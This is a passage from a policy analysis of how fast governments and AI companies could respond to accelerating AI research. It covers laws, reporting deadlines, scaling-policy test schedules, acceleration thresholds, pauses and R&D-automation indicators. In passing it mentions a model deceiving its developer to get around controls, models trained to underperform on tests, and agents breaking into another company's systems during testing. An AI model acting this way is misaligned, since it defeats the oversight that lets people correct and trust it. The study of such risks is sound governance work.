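Anthropic's acceleration gives an idea of how long the first steps take. The company's pace changed in about October 2025. METR thinks the company's models may have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research by July 2026, though where that threshold lies is disputed. Anthropic's August risk report still put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two.

The public learned that the pace had roughly doubled only when METR published its assessment in November, about 13 months after the change began and more than three months after the July models existed. At the doubled pace, the 12 weeks between METR's arrival at Anthropic and the publication of its assessment brought as much progress as nearly six months would have before.

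That was fairly quick for an outside investigation. METR's earlier report, which Chan and colleagues cite, covered risks at AI companies in February and March 2026 and came out in May. AI could have done some of the analysis faster, but METR also had to interview staff and weigh conflicting explanations, and Anthropic had to decide what to redact. If the same 12 weeks had come after four doublings in the accelerating example, they would have used up about 60% of the window before any government had begun to discuss the result.

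### How long laws take

California took almost 23 months to bring a law on advanced AI into force, counting from the introduction of an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that the governor vetoed that bill, which was stricter than the eventual law, later that year. The second bill, SB 53, passed fairly quickly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, dates its introduction to 7 January 2025 and its enactment to 29 September. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

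New York's RAISE Act took longer, although its content is similar. The bill was introduced in March 2025 and passed the legislature in June. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor had until the end of the year to act and signed it on 19 December, after negotiating significant changes. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments in March 2026. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, changes the date the law takes effect from the ninetieth day after the bill became law to 1 January 2027.

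The state also has to staff the office that will receive companies' reports. It made the office's first full-time hire in September 2026, nine months after the governor signed the law (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

The European Union's AI Act covers far more, from banned uses to rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) dates the proposal to 21 April 2021, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists when each part applies.

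| Law | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Proposed April 2021 | Apply from August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Proposed April 2021 | Apply from December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI inside regulated products | Proposed April 2021 | Apply from August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| California SB 53 | Introduced January 2025 | In force January 2026 | 12 months |
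| New York RAISE Act | Introduced March 2025 | In force January 2027 | 22 months |

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but companies needed technical standards that explained how to comply. According to Marcelin and Killmayer's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025), the European Commission requested these standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, and the Commission gave the delay as its reason for postponing the rules. The postponement itself took eight months, from its proposal on 19 November 2025 to its entry into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

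Expertise can be as scarce as standards. A draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits, but only from 2030. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the delay was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The legislature then dropped the requirement, and the law instead requires large developers just to describe how they use outside assessors.

### What the reporting deadlines cover

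Once these laws are in force, developers must report some incidents within days or hours. California gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. New York allows 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both states require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

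These deadlines apply to reporting an incident and don't make its discovery any faster. They also cover few early warnings, because most incidents defined in the laws involve harm that has already occurred. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A sudden doubling of research speed would not count as an incident under either law.

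Another requirement, closer to an early warning, is that large developers send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. After four doublings in the accelerating example, software efficiency would double two more times between one summary and the next. The summaries are confidential, and both states will publish anonymised information about incidents only once a year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

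### Where AI could save time

METR's investigation and California's law suggest that a fairly fast legal response would take roughly fifteen months, with three to verify the warning and twelve to pass a law and bring it into force. If AI research moved at a steady pace, the response would be in time with more than seven months to spare. If research accelerated, the response would miss even the 14-month window.

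If AI made verification ten times as fast, the total would fall to 12.3 months. That would be soon enough if the warning came at the start, but nearly eight months too late if it came after four doublings. Amdahl's law applies to governments as well as laboratories, and speeding up verification saves little here because putting a law in place takes most of the time. If a suitable law were already in force, only the three months of verification would remain, which would be soon enough in either case.

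The example is optimistic, since it allows no time for people to agree that they need a law or for companies to comply with it.

### Digital and physical defences

Carrying out a response takes much longer in some fields than in others. In computer security, defences could speed up along with threats, because an advance that helps an attacker find a flaw in a program can also help its developer find and repair it.

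However, the repair protects an organisation only once it is installed, so defence in computer security can move at AI speed only where organisations let it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that human procedures could still slow defenders down. A hospital may have to check that an update won't break its equipment before installing it, while an attacker needs to find only one unrepaired system.

In a biological attack, the virus copies and spreads itself, but defenders have to manufacture and deliver every dose of vaccine. If designing a vaccine took two months and producing and distributing it took ten, an AI that designed it instantly would shorten the response by only a sixth.

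The order in which capabilities arrive also matters. A model capable in biology might appear before its developer has adequate safeguards against misuse. If the safeguards came three months later, the world would be exposed for those three months, even if AI soon helped to improve them.

### Decisions in too little time

The warning window describes one danger at a time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) are more concerned about many consequential decisions arriving in quick succession. These might concern new weapons, the concentration of power, or whether AI systems deserve rights. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in under a decade.

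To illustrate this, they imagine the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the government had been forced to decide within a day, it would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

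MacAskill and Moorhouse expect "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up while people and institutions do not. If everything sped up equally, the same history would just happen faster. They compare asymmetric acceleration to living through the last century's technological changes with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

This affects the quality of decisions as well as their timing. Institutions often learn by making a mistake and correcting it some years later, which is of little use if the technology has changed completely by then. A backlog can also develop. A committee that can handle four major questions a year keeps up when three arise, but if technology moves ten times as fast, 30 arise and most go unanswered. A response could then be late even when the warning left enough time for it, because the people responsible were busy with something else.

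The argument about decisions requires only that important questions arise faster than people can settle them. It doesn't require a full century of progress in a decade, which is a much stronger claim than that AI software will improve quickly.

### Reasons the response might keep up

Governments can act faster in an emergency than they usually legislate. The Cuban missile crisis was over in thirteen days. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a key meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine within a month of the trial results. In both cases, the government used powers and organisations it already had, and few people doubted that there was an emergency. Test scores with several plausible interpretations are less likely to produce such agreement.

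The FDA case also shows that a fixed minimum delay can still apply in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may explain part of the wait.

AI could also speed up the response. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could accelerate safety research and support government work, if officials find safe ways to use it. An official with a good AI adviser might understand a technical warning in an hour instead of a week. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that human thinking and institutional schedules would still limit good decisions, and that some problems would arise before AI was good enough to help with them. Governments could ease this limit by letting AI make more of the decisions, but that would reduce human oversight when it matters most.

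A third reason for optimism is that AI's effects outside the laboratory may lag well behind its capabilities. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on *AI 2027*, points to Google's self-driving car project, Waymo, which began about 20 years ago and has improved through years of testing on real roads. When Waymo rented a car park in San Francisco, its idle cars began honking at each other at night, which its developers evidently hadn't foreseen. If AI needs this kind of experience to become good at most jobs, fast laboratory research will not immediately transform the world outside.

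Chan and colleagues take this possibility seriously. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything. Even very capable systems would have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators, and each month of delay would give people another month to respond.

The extra time depends on the danger. Someone using AI to build a new kind of weapon needs materials and a workshop, which could take months or years to arrange, while a cyberattack needs little more than a computer and a connection. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them, so a model can cause harm outside the laboratory before anyone releases it.

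### Why preparation has to come first

Chan and colleagues conclude that governments have to prepare before an intelligence explosion and activate those preparations as evidence comes in, because progress would outpace normal policymaking once the explosion began. Legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, and preparing early means governments don't have to complete the slowest steps after a warning arrives.

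Their proposals would shorten different steps. Standard reports on how much AI contributes to a company's research would help governments notice an acceleration, and outside auditors with permanent access could verify it without first negotiating entry. Emergency plans and war games would let officials work through some of their disagreements in advance. Governments could also agree with data-centre operators on procedures for pausing particular research workloads, and fund medical countermeasures while there is still time to manufacture them.

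Some agreements may be possible only in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a deal on how to share power once AI surpasses people. Countries or companies might accept one while nobody knows who will be ahead, but whoever took the lead would then have much less reason to sign.

The evidence dilemma still applies, since a government that prepares early has to guess which danger will come and may build the wrong defence. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse a badly designed emergency mechanism to slow research at every company except one it favours. Reporting requirements and medical stockpiles are easier to justify in advance than a power to halt research, because they would be useful even if AI progress never accelerated much further.

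## Can pauses, thresholds and test schedules be set in research time?

If a company tests its models every six months, half a year of progress happens between tests at the old pace of research, a year's worth at twice that pace, and five years' worth at ten times that pace. The same rule becomes much looser as research speeds up. One remedy is to make a rule take effect after a certain amount of progress, however long that takes. AI companies have tried this with test schedules and warning thresholds, but Anthropic's recent pauses run for a number of days or weeks.

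### Testing after a set amount of progress

Three companies originally scheduled their safety tests by effective compute. Anthropic's September 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's December 2023 framework called for them whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Google DeepMind aimed in its May 2024 framework to test at every sixfold increase.

How often tests are due depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) roughly estimates that the effective compute of leading models grew 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. The table uses that rate as the old pace.

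| Company | Increase that triggers tests | Interval at the old pace | At twice the pace | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2-fold | 2.3 months | 1.2 months | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 4-fold | 4.7 months | 2.3 months | 14 days |
| Google DeepMind | 6-fold | 6 months | 3 months | 18 days |

Anthropic's first policy also aimed to set its warning signs so that they would appear at about one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold increase between tests, a model that showed no warning signs at one test should not have been able to become dangerous before the next.

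A schedule like this can slow research down. Suppose research runs at ten times the old pace, each round of tests takes three weeks, and the company has to stop all development until the tests are finished. Under Anthropic's rule, each fourfold increase would then take five weeks instead of two, and the overall pace would fall to about four times the old one. If the company could continue development during the tests, the next round would be due before it had finished the current one.

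These schedules are weak because they require companies to estimate effective compute, and the estimates work best for pretraining. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that rules built around pretraining were becoming less effective as companies turned to models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3, for example, had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but was ahead of it by more than a year and a half of progress at the recent industry rate.

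Companies used calendar time to cover this gap. Anthropic's first policy also required tests every three months. Version 2.2 required them after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements, and Anthropic explained in a note that it was counting calendar months because it had no better measure. Requiring tests after a set time or a set amount of measured progress, whichever comes first, is more reliable than using either trigger alone. The time limit ensures that tests happen even if the measure misses some progress, while the progress threshold brings them forward if research accelerates.

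All three companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced risk reports due every three to six months, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still requires them. OpenAI decided in April 2025 to test any new or updated model that might plausibly reach a danger threshold. Google DeepMind committed in February 2025 to testing its most powerful models regularly, and to testing any other model that seemed exceptionally more capable than its predecessors.

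OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules now depend on the companies' own judgement of when a model has changed enough to matter, while Anthropic's again follow a calendar schedule. If METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled is right, Anthropic's models improved as much in the six months between its February and August 2026 reports as they would have in about a year at the old pace.

### A threshold on speed

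Anthropic also treats the pace of progress as a warning sign. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the threshold was two years of progress, at the average 2018–2024 rate, in a single year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year over that period, so the threshold meant growth of roughly 35 squared, or about 1,000-fold, in one year.

The company replaced that threshold in 2026. Cotra summarises the July version as two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

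OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a much higher threshold. A model reaches it by helping to produce a new generation in a fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that speed sustained for several months. At that speed, if confirming the result took three months, developers could make 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace in the meantime. Google DeepMind also has a threshold for acceleration. FutureSearch notes that the company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists it as not reached, and estimates a roughly 30% chance that a crossing will be reported by late 2027.

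Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was the first to use the new threshold. The company concluded that it had not yet reached the threshold, but according to SiliconANGLE it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

In the first week of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The same week, METR published its view that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly already crossed it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. They disagreed about whether the models had crossed the threshold, which serves as an early warning. Cotra thought, based on the public evidence, that Anthropic had crossed it.

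### Why nobody could say whether Anthropic had crossed it

Whether the rate of progress has already doubled depends on the baseline. On Epoch AI's index, models without reasoning gained 6 points a year, and the best models since September 2024 have gained 14 a year. Doubling the first rate gives a threshold of 12, which the industry passed in 2024, when AI was doing hardly any research, while doubling the second gives 28. Anthropic's wording favours the higher baseline because it refers to the fastest earlier rate, but somebody still has to decide how long a rate must last to be "sustained" and when AI began to contribute "much".

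The measure is also too imprecise for a sharp threshold. METR's main estimate of 1.9 had a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data could not distinguish a pace slightly below the threshold from one well above it. The estimate also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz recounts that published estimates for Anthropic rose from at least 1.5 in late September to 1.9 in November, partly because the later figure included more internal models.

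Anthropic could avoid this problem by counting the threshold as crossed unless it can show with reasonable confidence that the pace is below double. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, it could not have shown that. This rule would produce some false alarms, which are tolerable if an early warning leads to closer inspection but a serious drawback if it leads to a halt.

The requirement that AI cause the speedup also leaves room for disagreement. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, AI alone makes progress only 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast, depending on how the other causes are counted. Anthropic could then truthfully report that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, even though its overall pace had roughly doubled. In Cotra's summary, the threshold depends on the overall pace, and AI only has to be a plausible explanation for it. But a company that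 wanted to avoid the threshold could nearly always point to another explanation, such as hiring.

A threshold on observed speed also registers changes late. The July version helps by using the word "expect", which lets Anthropic act on a forecast. But forecasts need early indicators, and METR had asked for more of them in its review of the company's February risk report. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Among other things, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The July threshold covers that possibility.

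Finally, Anthropic writes the threshold, can revise it, and judges whether the threshold has been crossed. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to modify or ignore a threshold if they cross it and nothing bad seems to follow. This is especially likely with an early-warning threshold, which is meant to be crossed before anything bad happens.

### How six weeks became two or three days

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The policy set no length for the pause, which would have lasted as long as the safety work did, whatever the pace of research. Anthropic dropped this unilateral promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

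In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic was prepared to postpone pretraining further.

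The six-week delay seems to have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that may be true of Anthropic's position in the race.

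The six-week delay sets research back by much less than six weeks because Anthropic stops one training run while its research continues. Its staff and AI agents keep looking for better algorithms with the models they already have, and the January run can use whatever they find. Because the new model arrives six weeks late, the company loses the extra help it would have given in that time. If that help would have made research about 6% faster, the loss is roughly 6% of 42 days, or two and a half days. If it would have made research 50% faster, a third of the work would go undone, and the loss would be 14 days. Anthropic would lose the whole six weeks only if it also stopped its research.

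The 14-day wait has a larger effect, though it sounds weaker. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The effect is larger partly because the wait applies again to each new model, and partly because each wait sets researchers back further as research speeds up. At ten times the old pace, researchers who wait 14 days for a new model are working with AI that is behind by what used to be 140 days of progress.

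When research accelerates, rules written in calendar time can therefore become looser or stricter. A maximum interval between tests becomes looser because more research happens in each interval, but a minimum wait becomes stricter because no round of improvement can be shorter than the wait.

Even so, the waits under discussion are short. Amodei suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to extend the period. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had written of gaining "an extra year or two". If their figures (a 37-day delay from a 14-day wait and a 126-day delay from a 60-day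 wait) continued in a straight line, gaining one year would take a wait of about six months.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation so short that it is almost meaningless. Häggström assumes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI was improving itself. The six waits would total 12 weeks, but the real delay would be shorter because research would continue with the previous model during each wait.

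A company could also get around a waiting period. If only a significantly better model triggers the wait, a series of small updates might never trigger it. The wait covers only research aimed at improving capabilities, so a company could immediately use the model for safety research and apply the results to capabilities research too. An inspector would have to read many logs to detect this.

### Limiting the pace directly

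A government could limit how much AI capabilities may rise in a given period. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed. The government would not need a theory of what was driving progress to set such a limit, and faster research would not loosen it.

A monthly limit would be hard to enforce. A limit set at the recent trend of 14 points a year would allow about 1.2 points a month, but the confidence interval for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, is nearly seven points wide. The index also rises in steps, because months of progress appear all at once when a model is finished. The amount by which Claude Mythos Preview exceeded Anthropic's earlier trend would alone have used up about five months' allowance. A limit per year or per generation would suit the data better, but a company could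 then use most of its allowance in one jump.

The limit would sacrifice whatever good the faster models would have done, along with part of the leading company's advantage over developers not subject to the limit. A company could evade the limit by training a model to do badly on the tests in the index, or comply while continuing its research and holding back improvements until the limit was lifted. The government's choice of index could also be abused, since an index weighted towards coding would restrain a company that specialises in coding more than its rivals.

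Lifland favours a cap on the compute that companies use for AI R&D. A cap restrains the research, so fewer improvements accumulate while the limit is in force, and chips are easier to count than capabilities are to measure. But if researchers learned to run more experiments on the same chips, progress could still speed up, and the government would have to keep lowering the cap. Companies would also have an incentive to record research as customer use.

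Lifland would go further and pause AI R&D as soon as possible while seeking an agreement with China, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### What companies could report

Reporting generation times, as Ord proposes, would take companies little work, because they already know when each training run began and when staff started using the model. The reports would show whether rounds of improvement were getting shorter, which a capability index doesn't show directly. But steady generation times could be falsely reassuring, because progress can also accelerate through larger gains per round, so companies would have to report those gains too. A company that updates one model every week could also describe a whole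 year of updates as a single generation. Competitors could use published dates to predict when a company's next model will arrive, which is a reason to give the dates to a regulator in confidence.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how much companies have automated AI R&D and how well people still oversee it. The table describes six. Its effort ratings are based on the paper's recommendations, and the last column gives some ways each figure could mislead.

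| Indicator | What it would reveal | Effort | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| How compute is divided among uses | Whether AI labour is taking a growing share | Fairly low | A company relabels its workloads |
| Capital's share of R&D spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | Fairly low | Chip prices or salaries change |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work people still do | Moderate | Staff misremember or misreport |
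| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still decide what matters | Fairly low | People approve AI's choices unread |
| Experiments comparing people with and without AI | How much AI speeds up particular tasks | High | Staff hold back the tasks where AI helps most |
| Reviews of whether oversight caught past errors | Whether checks on AI's work succeed | Highest | Nobody ever finds the worst errors |

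The paper recommends using the indicators together because none is reliable alone. If AI were making more high-stakes decisions while reviewers were finding more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either change by itself. Several of the indicators could also change before capability scores do. The steep rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's R&D was public in September, well before METR published its estimate of the pace, and was a good reason to investigate.

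Chan and colleagues explain in their paper on the intelligence explosion that better estimates of the returns to research effort require data on how companies split R&D spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for AI labour. Regulators who collected these figures could therefore also learn something about whether an acceleration was likely to sustain itself.

Companies regard much of this as commercially sensitive, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that governments collect some indicators confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals protect secrets but could hide a sharp acceleration at one company. If one of five equally large companies doubled its pace and the others stayed the same, the industry average would rise by only 20%, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation. A regulator would therefore need each company's figures, even if it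 published only the average.

Somebody also has to check the figures. Amodei wants the law to require companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. METR had close to that access at Anthropic but could not publish most of its best evidence. A law could let a government auditor pass such evidence to officials without the company's consent. But the auditor would then hold details of how to speed up AI research, and a leak could speed up Anthropic's competitors.
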